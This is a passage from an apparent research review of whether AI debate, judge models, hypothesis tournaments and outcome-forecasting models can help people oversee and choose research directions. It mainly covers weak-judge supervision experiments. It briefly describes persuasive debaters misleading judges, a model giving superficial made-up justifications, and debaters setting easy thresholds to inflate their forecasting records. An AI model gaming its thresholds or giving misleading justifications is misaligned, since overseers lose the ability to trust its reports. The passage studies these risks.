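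The best-known early experiments were reading tests. Two debaters had read a long text and could quote from it to a judge who hadn't read it. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges answered questions about the text more accurately after such a debate than after questioning a single consultant. Khan and colleagues (2024) got the same result with strong AI debaters and weaker judges, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Stronger consultants made judges less accurate because, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed with them more often even though they argued for the wrong answer half the time.

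Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weak AI models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone, and its advantage over consultancy shrank. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the early gains came from debaters fetching evidence for the judge rather than from better checking. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

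A research director is partly in the position of the judge without the text. The debaters will have read thousands of papers that the director hasn't, and the debater for agenda B can quote an overlooked theorem from one of them. But neither debater can quote a paper that shows whether B's theory will hold for models that don't exist yet. The early gains should therefore carry over to checking the facts behind proposals, but much less to choosing between them.

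### Grading a stronger model's work

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported an experiment in which the judge could see the whole problem. A strong model wrote a solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model read the solution, decided whether it was right, and argued for its own verdict. The judge, a weaker model, then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

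The score averages the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
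| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes in score are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it did so mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions, the error Leike most wanted to avoid. Judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before.

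The experiment also bears on whether checking research is easier than doing it. Every debater model was better at judging solutions than at writing them. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems alone but judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. This was also true in the two pairings where debate failed, in which the critic judged solutions no better than the judge did. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

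Before it relies on debate, a laboratory can use programming problems to check whether its critic is better than its judge. To check this for research directions, it would need past choices with known right answers, and if it had those, it could train a model on them directly. The experimenters hope that critics will also help with fuzzier work, for example by pointing out a hidden confounding factor in a proposed experiment, but they didn't test this or train any model on the labels.

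### Judges who already have an opinion

Most research directors have views about an agenda before a debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether debate can lead people to give up a false belief. The experimenters chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the topic, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

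A total of 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who questioned a consultant. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people. The improvement within the debate group is probably real, but the two groups' final accuracy differed by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of that size.

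An accuracy of 57.6 percent on questions with two possible answers is also far below the reliability that Barnes wants from debate experiments. Accuracy was higher, at 74 percent, among judgements that people rated at least 75 out of 100 for confidence. When small groups voted, with more weight given to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

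Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance. When the experimenters instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved from 4 to 20 percent. The judge model in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues would have to imitate how people change their minds as well as what they believe, and some current models apparently don't change their minds the way people do.

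Judges can also trust the AI system they are supervising too much. Recchia and colleagues told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question GPT-3.5 before settling on an answer. When asked directly, the model answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. The participants answered 71 percent correctly, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, though in an exploratory analysis these people did better on the questions the model got wrong.

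In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading GPT-4's answer. Some also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, which didn't help. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

The models in both studies are old, and a pair of opposing arguments is much less than a full debate. Still, Recchia and colleagues set a sensible minimum standard by asking that a supervision method beat simply accepting the model's answer. A laboratory choosing a research agenda doesn't know how often the model's answer is right, so it can't tell whether its debates meet that standard.

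### Debaters who argue against their own view

Experimenters usually assign each debater a side, and debaters may be worse at defending a side they disagree with. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no right answer. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept only questions on which every model's view was stable. The models then debated one another in front of a weaker AI judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

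Carro and colleagues interpret the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That result supports debate as a way to find the truth only if the models' views tend to be true. If both debaters favour agenda A, the one arguing for A has an advantage, even if agenda B is better. A laboratory could look for this advantage by asking the debaters for their views beforehand, then running each debate twice with the sides swapped.

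Two other results suggest that the judge's own opinion matters a lot. When the experimenters described a judge who disagreed with a model's view, the model often chose to defend the judge's side instead. And the judge picked the same side in about 85 percent of repeated debates on a question, whichever models were arguing. Speaking order also mattered, as the second speaker usually had an advantage when debaters took turns. Having both debaters submit their statements simultaneously avoids this.

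### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist brings debate closer to research decisions by using it to choose between scientific hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. It consists of several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 models with different instructions. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the agents then work through a repeating cycle:

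1. **Generation.** One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating discussions among experts.
2. **Review.** Another agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards ideas with obvious flaws, searches for earlier work on the rest, and splits each hypothesis into assumptions that it checks separately.
3. **Paired debates.** A ranking agent takes two hypotheses, simulates a scientific debate about them over several turns, and picks the better one. Lower-ranked hypotheses get only a brief comparison.
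4. **Rating.** Every hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, which rises when it wins and falls when it loses.
5. **Evolution.** Another agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or departing from the leading ones. The old hypotheses stay in the tournament, and the new ones have to compete with them.
6. **Feedback.** A last agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

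Elo ratings come from chess. In the standard formula, a player rated R₁ beats a player rated R₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400)).

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 percent of the time. But unlike the result of a chess game, the result of a match between hypotheses depends on the ranking agent's opinion, so a high rating mainly predicts that the same agent will prefer that hypothesis again.

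This differs from AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, because one agent simulates both sides and picks the winner, no weaker judge supervises it, and nobody uses the verdicts to train the model. The simulated debates still seem to help. In Google's tests, the agent ranked strong hypotheses more accurately after a debate than after a simple comparison, and the order of presentation influenced it less.

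Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a Co-Scientist run had higher ratings than early ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are the system's own, not an independent measure of quality. They also asked experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

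### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory tests provide stronger evidence. In the first, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells, but all three already had some evidence in their favour. Co-Scientist then suggested drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against a non-leukaemia control, although two other types were less sensitive than the control. Two of seven drug combinations had a clear synergistic effect in both types of leukaemia cell tested.

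For liver fibrosis, experts chose three of the system's top-ranked treatment targets, and drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue. In a third field, Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species matched a discovery that a research group had not yet published.

These results show that the system and experts together can find hypotheses worth testing, but not that the ratings predict which ones those are. The paper's main text and methods report no laboratory test of lower-rated hypotheses for comparison, and the experts' choices may explain much of the success. If the oncologists had chosen five drugs from the bottom of the ranking, perhaps two or three would also have worked.

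A direct test of the ratings looks feasible for cell experiments like these. If 60 percent of high-rated drugs worked and 30 percent of low-rated ones did, testing about 42 of each would be enough to detect the difference by the statistical standards used earlier for supervisors. The researchers would have to pick the drugs by rating alone, without experts choosing among them.

### When the judge decides what counts as better

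*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a tournament can converge on ideas that persuade the judge but aren't true. Holding more matches doesn't solve this. If the judge prefers the idea with broader claims 60 percent of the time when two ideas are equally good, many matches would average out the luck but still leave that idea about 70 Elo points ahead. The evolution step would then base new ideas on the leaders, so broad claims would spread.

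Co-Scientist's reviewer can search the literature, which gives the system some protection against mistakes. The average novelty score the reviewer gave to already published ideas fell from 6.1 to 2.4 out of 10 when it could search. A search can correct a mistake about novelty by finding earlier papers, but it helps much less in deciding whether an idea is important.

Judge models can also disagree with each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four AI systems wrote research proposals on 100 topics in natural language processing, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the proposals in pairs. Both judges ranked the researchers' own system, InsightAgents, first overall and AI Scientist-v2 second, but they disagreed about which of the two was clearer. With ties counted as half a win, InsightAgents won 77 percent of the comparisons under GPT-5.6 Sol and 34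 percent under Claude Opus 4.8.

The judges were about as unreliable on significance as on clarity, though a funder may not care much about clarity. They agreed in only about 70 percent of comparisons on each, compared with at least 83 percent on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. Claude Opus 4.8 also changed its verdict on significance or clarity about a quarter of the time when it saw the same two proposals in the other order. A laboratory that relied on one judge model would not see that judges disagree, and would notice the effect of order only if it ran each comparison in both orders.

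Judges may agree because they share a preference. Ma and colleagues tested a version of InsightAgents that couldn't look up papers. Its proposals cited about two works each, typically from around 2021, whereas the full system cited recent papers. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, still rated the two versions almost equally. Ma and colleagues think this was partly because the judge was very familiar with the older work, which made those proposals easier for it to follow.

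In InsightAgents, "debate" means that three agents with different background reading draft one proposal together while a critic comments, and no agent argues for a rival proposal. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the discussion with a single agent that drafted and revised the proposal in one response. The single agent won only 33 percent of comparisons with the full system, and did worst on novelty and expected effectiveness. Discussion, or the extra computation that goes with it, evidently produces proposals that a judge model rates higher. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so it is unknown whether those from the full system would also have worked better.

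### Testing debate on completed projects

None of these experiments had judges use a debate to choose between research projects whose outcomes later became known. A trial on new projects could take years, so it would be faster to use finished projects, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest for testing decomposition. The projects would have to be too recent to appear in the debaters' training data, because a debater trained on the results could argue from hindsight.

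Similar tests already exist for AI systems that propose ideas without a debate. Ding and colleagues describe benchmarks that ask a system for a hypothesis and compare it with the findings of papers published after its training data ends. On one benchmark that hides the target paper, the best agents pass only about 20 percent of the time. A version for debate could work like this:

1. The experimenters collect pairs of proposals that could have competed for the same money and that teams then carried out. They keep only documents from before the work began.
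2. Specialists who haven't seen any debates decide which project in each pair turned out better, using criteria that the experimenters fixed in advance.
3. The experimenters randomly assign judges to choose alone, after a consultancy or after a debate. They exclude judges who know the results and give the debaters no internet access.
4. They compare how often each group picks the better project, and also how often the judges would have been right by accepting the model's first answer.

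If judges were right 60 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent after a debate, about 150 independent pairs for each method would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting the five-point improvement considered earlier would take about ten times as many. Few laboratories have that many finished projects, so several funders would probably have to pool their records.

The test would still leave out projects that funders rejected, which is the selective labels problem again. And a project that began and ended within the last year or two can't show what a theory like agenda B's is worth after ten years. Experimenters could study longer-term outcomes by using older models as debaters. A model whose training data ends in 2023 could debate projects that now have three years of results, but it would argue much worse than current models. The specialists in the second step would also often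 have to rely on proxy signals.

Ding and colleagues point out that tests based on later papers have a more basic limit, since they can only score ideas whose outcome is already known. They also cite a benchmark on which AI systems gave correct evidence and still predicted the wrong research result. A debate could fail in the same way if every quotation were accurate but the judge still chose the worse project. Running debates about past projects would at least show how often that happens.

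## Whether researchers can argue their way to agreement on good research

Nobody has run such a test on finished projects. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who scored proposals, argued about them and scored them again. It bears on a basic worry about debate, that the judge gets only what the debaters can put into words. If an experienced researcher prefers one agenda over another because of a hunch they can't explain, no debater can present that hunch. Debate can work for research decisions only if good judgement about research stays good when it is put into explicit reasons.

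### Knowledge that people can't put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face without being able to say how, and Polanyi thought scientists often sense a promising problem in the same way. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None got one working from written sources alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

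Building a laser is a different skill from choosing what to build, and a team that builds one badly soon finds out. Still, Collins's finding suggests that a written debate could leave out things people would learn by visiting the team.

Giving reasons might also make judgement worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about something unrelated. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and 0.11 for students who did. In a second experiment, 243 students chose between college courses. Giving reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion, as did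 rating every feature of every course.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons can focus people on the wrong criteria, and that rating many features makes the options seem more alike. A director who has to justify a choice might give too much weight to whatever is easiest to state.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who wrote the MIT Press Reader's account, doubt that the jam experiment shows so much. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they had to rely on memory. In an early version, five students explained their reactions to each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to prove anything. The students also lacked trained tasters' vocabulary. An experienced researcher judging proposals is probably more like the trained tasters than the students.

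Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people who change their minds after giving reasons don't necessarily change them for the worse. Experimenters need a standard to judge whether they did. The jam experiment used experts' ratings, but when a research proposal is being judged, the only standard available is usually other researchers' opinions.

### Groups that reason together

Structured elicitation, a family of methods for collecting expert judgements, is based on a more hopeful view of explicit reasons. Experts answer alone, learn what others think, and then answer again. The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, does this over repeated rounds of feedback. In IDEA, a newer method, experts discuss their answers before revising them.

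Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tested group discussion with an audience of 5,180 people. Everyone answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. When people answered again without discussion, the error of their average fell by less than 3 percent. In a smaller laboratory version, people said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

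However, one group's answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers. The benefit appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of several groups. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart, so the groups' errors were probably more likely to cancel out. A laboratory that wanted the same benefit would hold several separate debates before different judges and combine the verdicts. But some people in the audience had a rough idea of the Eiffel Tower's height, whereas perhaps nobody has a good idea of what agenda B will be worth in ten years.

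### What discussion did for research proposals

Baig and colleagues used a similar procedure to build TASTE, their benchmark of research taste:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each set of three, working alone and spending about six minutes per proposal.
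3. The four researchers split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and then each researcher revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues took each researcher's preferences between proposals and checked how often the two researchers in the other pair agreed.

The last step matters because two people who talk may end up agreeing even if neither has learned anything. The table shows how often researchers agreed with people outside their own pair. Choosing at random would produce agreement 50 percent of the time.

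| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise in agreement from 53 to 68 percent, which compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards. About six of those 15 points come from leaving out the less confident judgements, and the other nine from discussion. Across all confidence levels, agreement didn't rise at all, so discussion didn't bring researchers to a common view of which proposals were good. It may have made their confidence more informative, so that a researcher who felt sure after talking to a colleague had better reason to.

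Even that conclusion is shaky, because the figures for strong confidence come from 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and a single researcher supplied 30 of the 58. By the statistical standards used earlier for supervisors, detecting a rise from 59 to 68 percent would take about 450 comparisons before discussion and another 450 after.

Two other results make a real effect more plausible. Averaging the two partners' original scores produced 57 percent agreement, so the conversation seems to have added something beyond averaging. The improvement was also larger for pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. When the proposals in such a pair were written for different research questions, agreement rose from 59 to 79 percent, although a few proposals appeared in many of the pairs.

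The drop in agreement among less confident judgements resembles the audience experiment, where groups moved apart as their members converged. Those groups' combined answers still became more accurate, so lower agreement between pairs of researchers doesn't prove that their judgement got worse. But the audience experiment used questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, while Baig and colleagues had no results from the proposed experiments to compare with the scores.

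### Which disagreements a debate could settle

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table below lists what a debate could do about each cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share | What a debate could do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Identify an experiment or forecast that would help |
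| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Make the difference explicit |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Settle it by quoting the proposal |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Settle it by citing the work |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% | Settle it if somebody can clarify the text |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Settle it if the judge knows how much this counts |
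| Other | 19% | Depends on the case |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or missing knowledge of earlier work. An AI debater that has read the relevant work could correct most of these quickly, and that alone might make debate worthwhile. But 44 percent came from different expectations or weights, and the dispute between agendas A and B depends mainly on those.

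In one discussion, a researcher favoured a study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. The other researcher thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival proposal, citing earlier research. The first researcher ended up giving the two proposals equal scores, but both researchers kept their original order of preference. They understood each other's reasons but still weighed novelty differently.

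### How well AI models predicted the researchers' preferences

To make a benchmark from these scores, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers outside the original discussion matched that researcher's preference 77 percent of the time. However, the scores for the two proposals in a pair often came from different people. When the same outsider had scored both, agreement was 83 percent, but this covered only 50 of the pairs.

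Of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences most often, at 60 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro least often, at 41 percent. With only 92 pairs, luck could explain most of this range. If all 19 models guessed independently, the top score would average about 60 percent.

Fable 5 may still have some real ability, since its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. It also improved from 46 to 58 percent when it had to rate proposals one at a time. No other model they tested improved in both settings.

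Some of the models' mistakes occurred because they often judged how well a proposal answered the research question, although their instructions were to judge its quality instead. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69 percent of pairs written for different questions, but in only 31 percent of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

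The models also seemed to judge proposals by different criteria than the researchers did. These five models separately compared the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty, and they tended to prefer the ones they rated as more important. The researchers' choices had little to do with the models' ratings of importance and followed those of novelty more closely. Some of the gap between 60 and 77 percent may therefore reflect different priorities, and nobody knows whose priorities would lead to better research.

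The comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the models hadn't. Before discussion, strongly confident researchers agreed with outsiders on 59 percent of pairs that had a two-point gap and came from different questions, close to Fable 5's score. A model that reasons at length can object to its own view, so it isn't quite like a person who answers without discussion. But most of the models gained little from longer reasoning, and an opponent might have raised points they missed.

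A useful follow-up would test whether an AI debate could replace the conversation between colleagues. Researchers would score proposals alone, read a debate about them and revise their scores, and the experimenters would check agreement with outsiders as before. This would test debate as advice on something close to a real research decision. However, it would still measure agreement rather than how the projects turned out, and the proposals were for four-month, two-person projects, which are much smaller commitments than a year-long agenda.

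### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

A judge in a debate can pick the side that argued better without knowing which agenda is better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, at least in philosophy and similar fields. Two people who disagree about a moral theory can still agree that a particular objection to it is good. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts defending a position, and critiques of them, and had experts rate each critique on qualities such as correctness, clarity and how central a point it attacked.

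One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A weak critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", although that premise only reports what somebody believes. A stronger critique is that calling all her beliefs true amounts to endorsing her moral beliefs. Three experts rated the weak critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1 overall, while Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9.

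Discussion worked well on these ratings, leaving only three large disagreements. Four to six experts independently rated up to 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them, or about nine minutes per critique. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. The experts came to agree on how strong a critique was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct.

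Discussion worked much better here than in TASTE, but the results aren't directly comparable because this test measured whether the experts came to agree with each other, and nobody checked whether outsiders would have given the same ratings. The experts also shared a detailed scoring guide. One of the three remaining disagreements was about how intuitive a thought experiment was, and further argument may not change that kind of judgement.

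The dataset, called LMCA, has since grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. It makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Another 20 percent measures whether a model's answers are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates "A and B" as more likely than A alone. The rest comes from multiple-choice questions on decision theory. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because experts disagree with each other, the highest realistic score is about 85.

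In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. It scored 51 percent on TASTE, about what guessing would produce. TASTE is small, so Opus 5 might do somewhat better on a larger set of proposals. But the best available judge of arguments showed no sign that it could pick the proposals researchers preferred. A laboratory shouldn't assume that a model will choose good research because it judges debates well.

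In the 2025 tests, extra reasoning made little difference to how well models rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues guessed that models learn to reason on mathematics and code, and that this doesn't carry over. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later found that reasoning helped somewhat, cutting Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by about a quarter.

In the same experiment, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B, acting as a judge, gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 percent of the very weak critiques written by AI models, but to only 10 percent of equally weak ones written by people. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score. Part of the original difference may exist because the dataset's creators favoured AI-written critiques that confused earlier AI judges. The difference still matters for AI debate, where everything the judge reads comes from an AI model.

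### Research directions that models prefer

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tested which direction models prefer when they have to choose a project's next step. Other benchmarks score research taste by citations or experimental results. Trehan and Chopra made 80 pairs of possible directions for 19 recent machine-learning papers. One direction in each pair came from the paper's own suggestions for future work, and the other came from a similar paper. They gave eight models every pair in both orders.

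The models chose the authors' direction in both orders for 45 to 67.5 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They chose the other direction in both orders for 15 to 36 percent. The authors' direction isn't necessarily better, and matching it doesn't require much taste, since picking whichever direction most resembled the rest of the paper would have matched the authors 80 percent of the time. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61 percent of their answers, though each saw the options in only one order.

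The models' disagreements with the authors overlapped. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the other direction to the authors' own. When the authors proposed a practical application or a change of method, the models often preferred to test whether the work would scale or generalise. Trehan and Chopra didn't adjust for how often each kind of direction was available, so this pattern may not reflect a general preference. If it does, two debaters from different developers could both argue more easily for the same sort of project.

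Some of the differences between models look easier to resolve. One paper described a system for carrying out AI-generated research ideas, which succeeded with over 90 percent of ideas overall but less often with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.5 took the overall rate as a sign that carrying out ideas was mostly solved, and favored improving the training method. GPT-OSS 120B focused on the failures with complex ideas and favored improving the system. In a debate, each model would have an incentive to cite the figure that the other had played down, and the judge could check both in the paper.

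## Language models predicting results and the success of ideas

A judge could look up both of those figures, but neither shows whether better training or a better system would have helped more. A third model that isn't in the debate could try to predict that, and its forecast would give the judge a check on the debaters. Suppose a judge picks the better project 65 percent of the time after a debate, and a forecasting model does equally well without one. If their errors are independent, they agree in about 55 percent of cases and are right in 78 percent of those, so the director can save extra scrutiny for the cases where they disagree. If they make the same errors, their agreement doesn't make the choice any more likely to be right.

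Forecasting could also replace debate. A model trained on thousands of past projects might pick good ones without being able to explain why, which would avoid the problem of knowledge that nobody can put into words. But the main studies of forecasting don't compare it with debate, and their results depend heavily on what they count as success.

### Which of two ideas scores higher

Experimental results are the clearest measure of an idea's success. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with specialised training predicted neuroscience results better than human experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better.

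Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, asked the same question about specific benchmarks. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards for language tasks. They gave the model the research goal and a description of each method, without names, dates or results, and had it predict which method had scored higher. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the known winners.

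An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea in both orders of presentation. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent, but one that made an arbitrary choice and kept it when the order changed would score 50 percent. For a model that answers consistently, 50 percent is the fairer baseline.

| Model | Language tasks | Other fields, 2024 onwards | Test set from Wen, Si and colleagues |
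|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, reasoning first | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61% | 46% | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 with a paper search, no special training | not reported | not reported | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Best Qwen3-8B trained to reason first, on new data | 71% | 49% | 67% |

The model did well on the kind of task it was trained on. Its score in other fields may be lower partly because that test included pairs of methods with nearly equal scores, which are harder to judge. It still did clearly better than GPT-4.1 on the third test, which shared no ideas with the training data.

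The reasons the models gave were much worse than their predictions. One variant stopped reasoning during training and, after a penalty for short answers was added, repeated a few sentences before choosing. The variant in the last row of the table often gave superficial justifications, such as calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions had no dates. A judge in a debate should dismiss that argument, yet this variant had the best score on both tests of new data. A director who relied on it would have a useful forecast but no way to examine the reasoning behind it.

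### Experiments that agents proposed themselves

Research agents usually have to choose among their own ideas. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested in October how well six models do this, using seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, with a limit of 45 minutes on one processor for each.

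Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans did about as well, so the agents gained no measurable advantage from having searched the literature and being able to read the code. Averaging the forecasts of all six models lowered the score to 0.179, so a director could get a slightly better forecast from several outside models than from the agent that designed the experiment.

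The rankings were less useful. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one AI auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well, and agents tended to write down the obvious ones first. Of the 415 experiments, the auditors and novelty judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. All these ratings came from AI models, with no human comparison.

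Whether an experiment passes also depends on the threshold its agent chose. Four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own errors did more harm than random errors of the same size. AI reviewers read all four results as support for the idea, but three of the experiments passed because their agents had required a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because its agent had required 8. A debater who sets easy thresholds can build a good forecasting record without better judgement, so an opponent should be able to challenge the threshold before the experiment starts.

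### Citations and journal prestige

Citations provide far more data than new experiments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period in which one paper had many more citations than the other. After training on them, a version of Qwen3-30B chose the more cited paper in 83 percent of test pairs, up from 70 percent. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 scored 82 percent on the main test without this training.

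The models read the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report the results, so these scores don't show that a model can pick good proposals. Without the results, the task looks much harder. In a small test in late 2025, models had to rank 38 reinforcement learning papers by how quickly they gathered citations, using descriptions that left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual citation ranking.

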